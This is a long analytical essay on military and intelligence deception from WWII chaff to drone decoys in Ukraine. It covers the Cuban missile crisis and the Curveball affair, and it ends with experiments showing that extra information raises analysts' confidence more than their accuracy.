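The Germans soon began to use sources of information that chaff could not disrupt. The chaff hid individual bombers but showed the route of the whole formation, so controllers broadcast a running commentary on the formation's position, and fighter pilots flew into the formation and searched by eye. Because of these tactics, the British lost 7% of the bombers they sent to Peenemünde on 17 August. Other pilots hunted over the target in single-engined fighters that had no equipment for landing blind, and many crashed on the way home.

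German engineers also modified the Würzburg to measure more than the strength of an echo. One device used the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the target is moving. Another turned the echo into sound, so that an operator could hear the flutter caused by propellers. Prisoners captured in Normandy thought these devices were valuable, but every device shortened the radar's range. Gunners could instead use optical range finders, which foil doesn't affect, but these were less accurate than radar and gave only occasional readings.

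One of the best new channels was the British bombers' own H2S radar, which showed the navigator the ground below. Most crews left it on for the whole flight, and German receivers could detect it up to 60 miles away. General Schmid, who took over the night fighters, called it "the most reliable basis for plotting the enemy's courses". By early 1944 most German night fighters also had a new radar that used frequencies the foil did not affect.

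British bomber losses over Germany averaged 6.3% in January 1944 and reached 11.9% in the raid on Nuremberg at the end of March. The losses were due only partly to the new channels, because the night over Nuremberg was clear and the bombers left visible trails. The foil still protected the bombers from the guns. When strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers on 24 March, radar-guided guns accounted for 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

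For the Normandy landings, the British found a way to give foil decoys some of the motion they normally lack. Bombers dropped longer strips of foil to make coastal radars show two fleets approaching France north of the real landings. Ships are slow, so aircraft flying repeated circuits could move a cloud of foil forward at about the same speed.

### Decoy fires and false rocket sites

In 1941 the Germans also used decoys against British bombers, lighting fires in open country to imitate a city under attack, with explosions and sparks like those from damaged tram cables. On some raids these sites drew up to 69% of the bombs. They reproduced what a crew would see at night, but not the city's position. Few crews could check their position accurately enough to notice. On moonless nights that summer, fewer than 7% got within five miles of their target.

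H2S radar gave crews a second way to look for targets, so the Germans began to set out radar reflectors as well. O'Dell reports that a later version of the radar was much harder to fool, because a decoy site needed 500 reflectors per square mile, each aligned with the others to within a third of a degree.

Germany also built false sites for its V-2 rockets. An aerial photograph can show that a site exists, but not whether anyone plans to use it. R. V. Jones estimated from a captured map that the Germans meant to fire about 800 rockets a month, close to the intended 900. A map the Germans made for their own use had to be accurate, whereas a false site only had to look right from the air. Captured documents can also be faked, so Jones still had to decide whether to trust the map.

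### Scud launchers in Iraq

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and the American-led coalition sent many aircraft to find the launchers. Aircrews reported striking about 100. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large official study, concluded that most of these targets, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers to the sensors, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*.

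The aircraft were looking for a shape and some heat in the desert at night, often from a long way off. A decoy cannot copy a missile launch, but even seeing a launch seldom enabled crews to attack the launcher. According to a passage of the survey's summary report quoted by PBS, strike crews saw 42 launches but could find the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases.

This helps explain why so many of the targets were false. Real launchers were hidden, while decoys are useful only if they are found. Suppose there were 20 of each, and a search had a 5% chance of finding any particular launcher and a 50% chance of finding any particular decoy. It would find one launcher and ten decoys on average, so about 91% of the targets would be false even though launchers and decoys were equally common.

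Analysts could have checked the crews' strike reports without a new sensor, by comparing them with the number of mobile launchers the allies had identified in Iraq's possession. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, put that number at 20, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews had reported striking five times that many. Repeated attacks on the same vehicles could account for some of the difference, but a gap that large should have raised doubts about the reports.

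American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, but Iraq later said it had lost none. Time reported that UN weapons inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of some launchers after the war, had no evidence to disprove Iraq's claim, and a Pentagon spokesman conceded that the damage was less than previously thought. A critic named Miller also argued that the raids had destroyed no mobile launchers, but his account is not fully independent of the inspectors' because he relied at least partly on William Ritter, a wartime Scud analyst who had joined their staff. Iraq also had some control over what the inspectors learned, because it said it had scrapped the remaining launchers itself.

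### Counting wrecks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO aircraft attacked Serbian forces in Kosovo, usually from high altitude and without troops on the ground to check the results. The Serbs made fake guns and painted false roads. A NATO pilot's account, published by NDU Press (2019), describes more and more decoys appearing as the campaign went on. From several kilometres up, a dummy gun needed only the right outline to pass for a real one. Anyone standing beside it would have seen the difference, but NATO's investigators could not inspect the sites until the war was over.

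*Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes how they then spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. Newsweek obtained a US Air Force report of the results, which The Irish Times summarised in *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*. The Air Force report listed 58 successful strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed. The table also gives the losses claimed by a Yugoslav general, Nebojša Pavković, as reported in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*.

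| Equipment | NATO's wartime claim | Report obtained by Newsweek | Yugoslav claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 14 | 7 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 18 | 3 |
| Artillery | 450 | 20 | 13 anti-tank guns and some other pieces |

The newspaper's reporter drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas and saw only four damaged army trucks, two abandoned lorries and a destroyed jeep.

The US Air Force disputed Newsweek's conclusions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* argues that Newsweek had only a working draft of one part of the study, which covered equipment still in Kosovo when the team arrived. General John Corley, who led the assessment, told reporters that armies normally clear a battlefield after fighting, and that the Serbs had removed damaged vehicles for repair or spare parts. In September 1999 NATO published a revised count of 93 tanks hit.

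For both counts to be right, the Serbs would have had to remove about 85% of the tanks that NATO hit. That would have been hard with enemy aircraft overhead, though NATO said that cloud often gave the Serbs cover, and a tank that was only damaged might have driven away. The Serbs partly controlled what the ground survey found, because they could remove wrecks but couldn't add ones that NATO had not made. The 14 wrecks are therefore good evidence that at least 14 tanks were destroyed, but weak evidence that there were no more.

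NATO's review also had weaknesses. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine says that pilots claimed 181 tank hits, but one analysis staff judged only 124 of them plausible and another only 110. It adds that 916 of the 956 weapons used against tanks were unguided bombs. It also quotes the ground team's view that pilots had probably misidentified many vehicles, including civilian ones.

Decoys may explain little of the dispute. According to The Independent, NATO's review classed nine claims as decoys and 60 as impossible to confirm. Even if all nine concerned tanks, they would make up only 5% of the tank hits that pilots claimed. The true share could be higher. A canvas tank leaves little to find after a bomb hits it, so some of the 60 unconfirmed claims may also have been decoys.

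### India's 1998 nuclear tests

India had to make a busy site look quiet. In 1995 American satellites had photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, and the test did not take place. Seeing the evidence also gave the Indians an idea of what American analysts were looking for.

Before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, engineers worked mostly at night and scheduled their work around satellite passes. They returned heavy machinery to the same places before morning and covered cables with sand and vegetation, so that the site looked the same each time a satellite photographed it.

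More photographs gave less protection than they seemed to. Suppose the engineers worked for a third of each day. If they could not predict when satellites would pass, ten passes would miss all of the work only about 1.7% of the time. If they knew the schedule, they could work between passes so that all ten missed it. The ten photographs would then give an analyst hardly more information than one, because all ten depended on the same timetable.

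A source on the ground, or a satellite on an unfamiliar orbit, could have exposed the difference. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, said American human intelligence was seriously limited. American officials also had an open source, the election manifesto in which India's new ruling party had promised to make nuclear weapons part of the country's defences. Jeremiah found that they gave this promise too little weight because they assumed the new government would behave much as they would have.

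### Drones in Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones with the armed ones it sends into Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, one made of foam and one of wood. Each contains a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back to its source and makes a small drone look like an armed one. Unlike chaff, these decoys fly under their own power, so a radar that measures speed will not expose them. Radar also cannot detect that they carry no warhead.

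Decoys reportedly make up about half of the drones in these attacks. The Ukrainians know this, but the decoys still work because nobody can easily tell which drones are armed. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

A second sensor would have to be reliable before a defender could let a drone through. Suppose an interceptor costs $500,000, always hits, and prevents $5 million of damage if the drone is armed. Firing is worthwhile unless the chance of a warhead is below 10%. If half the drones are armed, a "decoy" reading can lower the chance that far only if decoys are at least nine times as likely as armed drones to produce it.

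Ukraine also has a cheaper option, the $2,500 Sting interceptor drone. At that price, and with the same damage at stake, the sensor's reading would have to be about 2,000 times as likely to come from a decoy as from a real drone to justify holding fire. It makes more sense to shoot at everything, so telling real drones from decoys matters much less.

In 2022 Ukrainian forces also built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, for Russian reconnaissance drones to film. That August, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. An American diplomat remarked that the Russians had claimed to hit more launchers than the United States had sent. Russia could have found the mistake by adding up its own claims, as the coalition could have done in Iraq.

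Checking a suspicious report can also expose the side that checks it. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk, describes making a fake radio call in January 2025, posing as a soldier asking for help from a particular trench. The Ukrainians didn't know who held the trench. The Russians, who were listening, sent two men to look, and a Ukrainian drone with a thermal camera filmed them coming out of a bunker. The Russians had checked an intercept against direct observation, as a careful analyst would recommend, but this showed the Ukrainians that Russians held the position.

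### Misleading automated image recognition

In the clearest documented attempt to confuse image recognition in this war, Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers as camouflage in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

A person looking at the same photograph would see a bomber with tyres on it. A second way of interpreting the picture is enough to expose this trick, so separate processing helps here even without separate collection, unless both interpreters use the same model.

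There is less evidence that decoys mislead automated targeting in battle. Maurin proposes aiming deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but says that its effect on classifiers is proposed rather than observed. He also owns a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He expects any advantage to fade quickly once the defenders can train their software on confirmed examples of a fake.

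### The 2026 Iran war

American forces have used automated analysis on a much larger scale in Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month, an average of one every three or four minutes. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. If so, few targets can have been carefully checked against a second kind of source.

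Iran says many of the strikes were wasted. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, describes footage of attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV has an obvious interest in that conclusion and could choose which strikes to discuss. While the war continues, outside investigators can't search the ground as NATO's team did in Kosovo.

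The United States also has decoys there. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, describe wreckage that is the clearest evidence yet that American forces use the ADM-160, a small flying decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar. An Iranian crew that turns on another radar to examine one risks revealing that radar's position, as the Russian soldiers revealed theirs.

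Some of the deception in this war needs no physical decoy. Wolman (2026), in *Not Only Missiles and Aircraft*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, describes both dummy targets and satellite images manipulated with AI. A forged image costs almost nothing compared with a field of dummies. It can fool journalists, the public and governments that rely on other people's pictures, but an intelligence service with its own satellite can check by photographing the site itself.

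### The cost of copying several signatures

Suppose a deceiver wants to fake a battalion of 40 tanks. The prices here are invented. For each tank, a canvas shape costs $2,000, a heater to imitate a warm engine costs $1,000, and radar reflectors cost $1,000. A team to imitate the battalion's radio traffic costs $100,000 regardless of the number of tanks. The last column counts the pairs of signatures that must agree with each other.

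| Signatures copied | Total cost | Pairs that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | $80,000 | 0 |
| Appearance and heat | $120,000 | 1 |
| Appearance, heat and radar return | $160,000 | 3 |
| All of these and radio traffic | $260,000 | 6 |
| All of these and human observation | $260,000 plus guards and controlled witnesses | 10 |

Copying all four technical signatures costs a little over three times as much as copying the appearance alone. This is still far cheaper than a real tank, so cost alone won't stop a determined deceiver. Skilled people may be scarcer than money, as the British found in 1943 when the army could not spare enough signallers to support its fictitious divisions.

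The cost of deceiving human observers is harder to estimate. A canvas tank won't convince a person who touches it, so the deceiver has to keep strangers away or control what they report. Guards and drivers also learn that the tanks are fake, and any of them might reveal it.

The signatures must also be consistent with each other. If the radio traffic suggests that the battalion drove all night, the engines should be warm in the morning and there should be fresh tracks. If each pair of signatures independently has a 5% chance of a visible mismatch, four technical signatures have a 26% chance of at least one mismatch, and all five have a 40% chance. Somebody has to compare the streams to find these mismatches, so a service that processes them separately must still bring the details together afterwards. A device that imitates several signatures at once, like the emitters that Posey and Zesinger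 describe, reduces both the cost and the mismatches.

Deceivers rarely need to imitate everything a sensor can detect, because it is often easier to avoid the sensor or keep it at a distance than to fool it. Fighters kept German cameras away from Kent, India worked between satellite passes, and the threat of missiles kept NATO's pilots high above Kosovo.

Sometimes the easiest way to make a convincing decoy is to use the real thing. In January 1944 the Germans learned how to jam Oboe, which guided British bombers by radio signals from England, and the share of bombs on target fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British moved Oboe to other wavelengths but kept the old signal on the air, and O'Dell reports that this ruse worked for more than six months. The Germans could not have detected the ruse by examining the old signal, because it was genuine. They might still have discovered the change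 by comparing their jamming records with where the bombs fell.

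## Cases where separate streams caught a deception, and where they did not

Historical counts probably miss many failed deceptions, so it is useful to consider one that failed. In 1962 the Soviet Union tried to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly, but American intelligence found them before it judged any of them ready to fire. In later failures over Iraq's weapons, and over the CIA's own agents in Cuba and East Germany, American intelligence had several sources but misjudged what connected them.

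### How the Soviet Union hid its missiles

Hansen's *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) describes a plan that a handful of officers wrote by hand. For months they transmitted nothing about it, even in code, and relied on couriers instead. The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Russia, and issued many of the troops with skis and felt boots. Ships' captains learned they were going to Cuba only when they opened sealed envelopes in the Atlantic. The soldiers stayed below decks except for a few minutes at night.

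In Cuba, crews unloaded the weapons in darkness and convoys drove at night. People living within a mile of the waterfront at Mariel, one of the missile ports, had to leave their homes. Units in the field kept almost complete radio silence, so American listeners had little Soviet traffic to intercept.

The Soviets made much less effort to hide the missiles from cameras. A launch site had concrete slabs, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of cable, yet one official had been confident that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. The crews did not try to conceal them from aircraft until after President Kennedy had announced their discovery.

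People on the ground were harder to avoid, since the missile carriers knocked down telephone poles as they passed through small towns. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer, Hansen's only source for this, Cuban intelligence responded to the talk by leaking accurate details through exile groups that the CIA distrusted. It had also been holding back letters to Miami that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles since June, and in late September it let some 17,000 of them through. If his account is right, the Cubans protected the secret by having it come from people whom American analysts had learned to ignore.

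### Hundreds of false sightings

The analysts had good reason to be suspicious of reports of missiles in Cuba. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a review for the agency's director, counted 211 reports of missile activity there from before 1962, all of them false or misreadings of something else. An earlier version of the review put the number at 282 by July, according to the CIA Inspector General's survey, *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962).

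The CIA therefore compared reports from refugees and agents with aerial photographs. Between the end of May and early October, photo interpreters published their findings on 138 reports. Only three described missile activity that the interpreters could not link to anti-aircraft or coastal-defence missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three.

Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles began to arrive that summer, so refugees' reports of missiles were more often correct but harder to use. Someone who saw a missile on a lorry had probably seen an SA-2, which was about 10 metres long. Analysts could expect many such sightings whether or not nuclear missiles were also arriving, so their likelihood ratio, as used in the earlier Bayesian calculation, was close to 1. The SS-4, a nuclear missile with a range of about 1,900 kilometres, was about 20 metres long, so a witness who could describe the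 length of the load was far more useful than one who had simply seen "a missile".

On the night of 12 September, a refugee saw a convoy of 20 Soviet lorries in Havana, pulling trailers 65 to 70 feet long. The trailers carried canvas-covered objects that the witness thought resembled SS-4s. Another refugee saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, west of Havana, on 17 September. When the second report arrived, analysts tentatively concluded that both people had seen the same convoy and that it might have carried SS-4s. Even if they had seen the same lorries, the two witnesses could have made separate mistakes about them, so the second report supported the first. It also gave analysts a place to look.

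The CIA's Inspector General found 85 reports of suspected missile activity distributed between 23 August and 14 October, eight of which specialists considered especially significant. Reports reached Washington an average of about 19 days after the sighting, because refugees first had to leave Cuba and agents often relied on secret writing.

### The September estimate

On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate, printed in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for its political advantages. They judged that placing nuclear missiles there would be incompatible with Soviet policy, because Moscow had not put such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites and would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction.

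The estimators finished a day before the first of the eight significant sighting reports went out, so they had not ignored those reports. They had reasoned from past Soviet behaviour. Lehman thought they gave too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to the likelihood that Soviet troops were manning the new installations, both of which already broke the pattern of earlier Soviet aid.

The CIA's director, John McCone, reached the opposite conclusion from the same information. He thought the Soviets would not build such expensive air defences unless they were meant to protect something, and these were too large for anything yet found behind them. He cabled this suspicion repeatedly from his honeymoon in France. The Inspector General looked for evidence that McCone had and others lacked, and found none.

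His explanation was partly wrong, however. He believed the SA-2s were there to keep spy planes away, but according to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, the Soviets intended them to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack.

The estimate also affected how officials presented new evidence. On 2 October the CIA distributed 199 copies of a report that Soviet personnel had unloaded rockets more than 20 metres long at Mariel on 19 September. Headquarters added a comment that the source had more likely seen SA-2s, although these were only half that length. The CIA's Inspector General concluded that the source was probably right. Headquarters had no better evidence about the cargo, only the estimate's reasoning and photographs from August. Readers received the sighting already combined with headquarters' disbelief, the kind of contamination that separate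 processing should prevent. The survey found no other example, so this was probably not a general habit.

### Waiting for photographs

In mid-August McCone asked analysts to check reports of missiles against photographs. The Inspector General believed that as people passed this instruction on, it became a ban on publishing unconfirmed reports. The ban did little harm as long as aircraft kept photographing the whole island.

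On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed sites in western Cuba for the SA-2, the type of missile that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Within days another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace and one was lost over China. At a White House meeting on 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to the CIA's proposal for long flights over the rest of Cuba. Officials replaced them with four shorter flights. All four avoided the known SA-2 sites, and two stayed offshore.

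None of the four covered San Cristóbal. Holland mainly blames the administration's caution, but the Inspector General found that the CIA's own request for the next flight also left out western Cuba. The planners wanted to find missile sites in new areas, and nobody seems to have proposed flying back over the SA-2s to see what they were protecting.

Weather added to the delay. According to the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, planners normally launched a U-2 only if they expected less than 25% cloud cover over most of the important targets. The four flights took until 7 October to complete.

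Few of the analysts working on Cuba were cleared to know the flight plans. Lehman found that the analysts had asked for photographs of San Cristóbal without knowing that no flight there was planned. The earlier photographs could not show what had arrived since. According to Lehman, SS-4 equipment at San Cristóbal could first have been photographed on 17 September, almost three weeks after the last flight over the area.

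A second ban, meant to prevent leaks about offensive weapons, kept the sightings out of a daily summary on Cuba. The ban did not apply to the President's intelligence briefing, but the briefing's writers took most of their Cuban material from that summary. Lehman estimated that without the ban Kennedy might have heard about San Cristóbal just over a week earlier, though Lehman was far from certain.

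### The flight of 14 October

In the first days of October, CIA staff prepared a target card to request photographs of a four-sided area near San Cristóbal, and the card named the SS-4. Holland cites another human source, a Cuban agent who had reported in secret writing on 7 September that very secret work was under way in the same area.

CIA officers feared that the White House would dismiss a request from their own agency as biased, so they briefed a colonel from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and asked him to request the flight. This helped get the photographs but also hid where the suspicion had started. An official who heard about San Cristóbal from both agencies could easily have counted one set of reports twice.

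Accounts differ on how much the human reports influenced the flight. According to Lehman, the first recommendation to the committee that met on 9 October was to send a U-2 over the suspected missile site. McCone wrote in December that it was "simply not the case" that the aircraft went there because anyone suspected missiles. He had been trying to remove the flight restrictions on principle, and Holland thinks he didn't want future flights to depend on human reports. The two accounts can be reconciled, because McCone's pressure helped win permission for a flight over western Cuba, and the target card helped decide which part of the region the aircraft would cross.

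The pilot passed over San Cristóbal and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Interpreters identified the missiles on 15 October. Four days later, the *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* judged that they were probably the missiles people had reported moving into the area in September.

The refugees' reports could not have proved the case alone. Hundreds of similar stories had been false, and a sketch of a lorry would hardly have been enough for Kennedy to confront Moscow. Aerial photographs could provide the proof, but only if a plane flew over the right place after the equipment arrived. Until September, U-2s had flown the length of Cuba twice a month. If those flights had continued, one might have found the sites without the refugees' reports, weather permitting. The reports therefore mattered so much partly because the United States had restricted its own flights.

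The deception failed to hide the launch sites, but it largely succeeded in hiding the troops and warheads, even from the two streams together. The Soviet force numbered nearly 42,000, about four times the American estimate. A memorandum of 29 October in the CIA's *The Aftermath* records that nobody had yet identified a nuclear warhead in Cuba, although Hansen reports that the first had arrived on 4 October.

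### Curveball and the sources behind him

The Iraqi case began with one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. According to the Silberman–Robb commission, which reported to President George W. Bush in 2005 on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, German officers questioned him and passed the results to the DIA's human-intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. That service did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth, and the Germans would not let American officers question him.

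In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the UN Security Council and cited four human sources. They were the chemical engineer, a civil engineer, a third person "in a position to know", and an Iraqi major who had defected.

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced the major. The DIA published a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his original report, and both the estimate and Powell's speech relied on it. Another supporting source had provided a single report in 2001 and withdrew it after the invasion. Curveball admitted to the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had made his story up.

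If each of the four sources had deserved the likelihood ratio of 4 from the earlier example, their combined ratio would have been 256, enough to raise a probability of 30% to about 99%. Without Curveball, the major and the source who recanted, at most one report remains, which would raise the same 30% only to about 63%.

Britain's support for the claim also relied on Curveball, so the two governments appeared to confirm each other while using the same source. The Butler review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, found that Britain's assessment of mobile biological production depended on reports from a foreign partner service, and judged those reports seriously flawed.

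### Reading satellite images in the light of the story

Curveball described lorries driving in and out of a building at Djerf al-Nadaf, south-east of Baghdad. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he had described. According to the Silberman–Robb commission, analysts supposed that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive anyone studying satellite images. Investigators who visited after the invasion found that the wall was real and that the lorries could not have used the entrance.

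The commission found a related mistake about chemical weapons. Analysts treated a certain kind of tanker lorry as a sign that chemical weapons were present, and saw more of this lorry activity in 2002. But American satellites had begun to photograph the suspect sites more often, which would have produced more sightings even if nothing on the ground had changed. The lorries also had innocent uses, such as carrying water in case of fire.

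The analysts' suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995. But if an analyst takes a lorry as evidence of weapons and a blocked entrance as evidence of concealment, no photograph can count against the claim. The satellite was a separate channel, but analysts interpreted its images with Curveball's account already in mind.

### Doubts that did not reach the right people

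Some officials had doubts about Curveball well before the war. The only American intelligence official known to have met him by then saw him in May 2000 for a medical test. The official noticed that he seemed hungover and spoke good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In the autumn of 2002, a German official warned a senior CIA operations officer that Curveball might be inventing things. That December, operations officers raised their concerns with the agency's weapons analysts, but the analysts defended his reports. The senior operations officer later told the commission that he had also warned the CIA's leaders shortly before Powell's speech, but they did not remember such a warning.

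Even when someone reported a doubt, it could make no difference. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, the official who had met Curveball put his concerns in writing just before the speech, and a superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

In Britain, secrecy kept the relevant experts from seeing an important report. In September 2002 MI6, the foreign intelligence service, received a report from a new source that seemed to confirm that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. Weapons specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff were then objecting to the wording of a government dossier. Their superiors accepted that the new report answered the objections, but MI6 considered it too sensitive to show the specialists. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, and the Butler review concluded that the specialists should have seen it.

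These units were separated much as defenders of separate processing recommend, but much of the final comparison never took place. A service that distributes a report through several separate units must also make sure that any later warning reaches everyone who used the report. The DIA correctly warned about the major five months before the estimate, but the warning had no effect because nobody attached it to the report.

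### The CIA's agents in Cuba and East Germany

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, defected to the Americans in Vienna. He told them that nearly all the agents the CIA thought it had in Cuba were working for Fidel Castro's government. Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst, puts the number at more than four dozen in his book *Castro's Secrets* (2012). That summer Cuban television showed secretly recorded film of American officers dealing with their supposed agents.

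The East German case came to light mainly after the state collapsed, through its files and former officers. Markus Wolf, who had run its foreign intelligence service, claimed in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country was a double agent. Wolf had an obvious reason to boast, but Robert Gates, who became head of the CIA in 1991, also acknowledged in his memoirs that double agents had duped the agency in both countries.

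Public accounts credit these discoveries to a defector, former officers and files, not to satellites or intercepts. Technical sources may have raised suspicions that remain secret, but they were poorly suited to detecting this kind of deception. Analysts can use imagery to check a claim about a tank division, but an agent whose reports are mostly true or trivial will pass such checks for years.

In each country, a single opposing service ran the agents, just as one had run Fortitude's double agents. Aspillaga was useful because he came from inside the Cuban service and could describe how it controlled its agents.

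### What the cases have in common

The table compares the three cases on the four kinds of independence set out earlier.

| | Cuba, 1962 | Iraq, 2002–2003 | CIA agents in Cuba and East Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate collection | Yes, by refugees, agents and cameras | Partly, but one DIA service handled several of the human sources | Many agents, but all in the human stream |
| Separate processing | Mostly, though the estimate coloured at least one sighting | Weak, because analysts read images in the light of human claims | Could not have removed the common author |
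| Separate reporting | No, because human reports had to wait for photographs | Yes, but warnings did not follow the reports they concerned | Could not have removed the common author |
| Freedom from a common cause | Largely, since the Soviets controlled neither all the witnesses nor the U-2 | No | No |

American intelligence found the missiles in Cuba without separate reporting, though the lack of it delayed the discovery. In Iraq, separate reporting lines allowed a known fabricator to remain in use as a source. Cuba is the only one of the three cases in which the sources were largely free of a common cause, which suggests that this independence matters more than how a service organises its staff.

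Three cases cannot establish that as a general rule. They became well known because something went badly wrong or nearly did, and the investigators who reconstructed them already knew how they ended. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the independence of the sources. In Cuba, for example, the Soviets might have done better if they had camouflaged the launch sites from the start. The cases can still disprove the claim that separate reporting always protects against deception, because one clear exception is enough.

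They also give little idea of how often a service that trusts such warnings would raise a false alarm. Reports from Cuba a few weeks later provide a partial check. After the Soviets said they had removed all their missiles, sources on the island sent many reports that some were still hidden there. According to a memorandum of 29 November 1962 in the CIA's collection, most of these sources were untested, some of the reports were plainly wrong, and photographs had not clearly confirmed any of them.

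The analysts turned to a third kind of evidence, the size of ships' hatches. Only seven of the Soviet cargo ships involved had hatches large enough to load the missiles, and those ships had made 13 voyages to Cuba during the build-up. Six of the voyages had almost certainly carried missiles, probably at least six missiles each. That accounts for 36, fairly close to the 42 the Soviets said they had delivered and withdrawn. The CIA could not rule out that a few remained, but this time it had good reason to doubt the witnesses.

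## Experiments with human analysts

In the Cuba and Iraq cases, analysts' expectations affected how they read new reports, but investigators could only reconstruct this afterwards. In an experiment, by contrast, the researcher knows the right answer in advance, controls what each participant sees and can change one thing at a time. Heuer drew on such experiments in 1981 to argue that a service worried about deception should improve its analysis before its collection.

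### More information, more confidence

Heuer's main claim was that extra information generally makes experts much more confident without making them more accurate. Paul Slovic described one of the experiments behind this claim in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight expert horse-race handicappers each saw a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they most wanted. They then predicted the first five finishers in 40 past races, with the identifying details removed. They did this four times, first with 5 facts per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40.

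According to Collins, in *Additional information*, accuracy stayed at 17% however many facts the handicappers had, while their confidence rose from 19% to over 30%. Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), a blog's transcription of part of the talk, adds that the handicappers judged races a second time, and that their rankings changed more between the two attempts when they had more facts. Each accuracy figure comes from only 320 predictions, so chance could have hidden an improvement of three or four percentage points, but it is unlikely to have hidden one as large as the rise in confidence.

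Stuart Oskamp found much the same in 1965 with 32 psychologists, who read one person's case file in four parts. After each part they answered 25 multiple-choice questions about the person, on which guessing would have scored 20%. Their confidence rose from about 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

Later work supports a slightly weaker claim. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy, so accuracy may still have improved somewhat. In one of them, experts on college football predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Extra information can also do harm. In a betting experiment reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans won less money when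 they knew the names of the teams, but still believed that the names helped them.

Heuer added a qualification in *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). More detail about things an analyst has already considered rarely improves a judgment, but accuracy does improve if new information corrects an important fact or shows that the analyst's whole picture of the situation is wrong. A report that the enemy has been writing an agent's messages since the spring is therefore more useful than a handicapper's fortieth fact about a horse, which usually just adds detail.

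### Consistent reports and discredited ones

Heuer also argued that people trust a small set of consistent reports more than a larger set containing some contradictions. He cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of test scores. People were more confident when the two tests usually gave similar results, although two less similar tests would have predicted the grades better.

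Suppose each of two tests alone accounts for 25% of the variation in grades. Together they account for 50% if they are uncorrelated, but only 28% if the correlation between them is 0.8. At that correlation, the second test adds almost nothing, but the scores agree more often, and people take that agreement as a reason for confidence. An analyst with two agents who share a source faces the same problem.

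People also tend to treat a source as either reliable or unreliable, and then forget any doubt they had about it. If an analyst accepts three independent reports that are each 80% likely to be accurate, a conclusion that needs all three to be right is only 51% likely to be sound.

A report can go on influencing people after they learn it is false. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others only 10, then explained that the scores were made up. Participants still tended to rate their own ability in line with the false scores, and people who had only watched tended to rate the participants' ability the same way.

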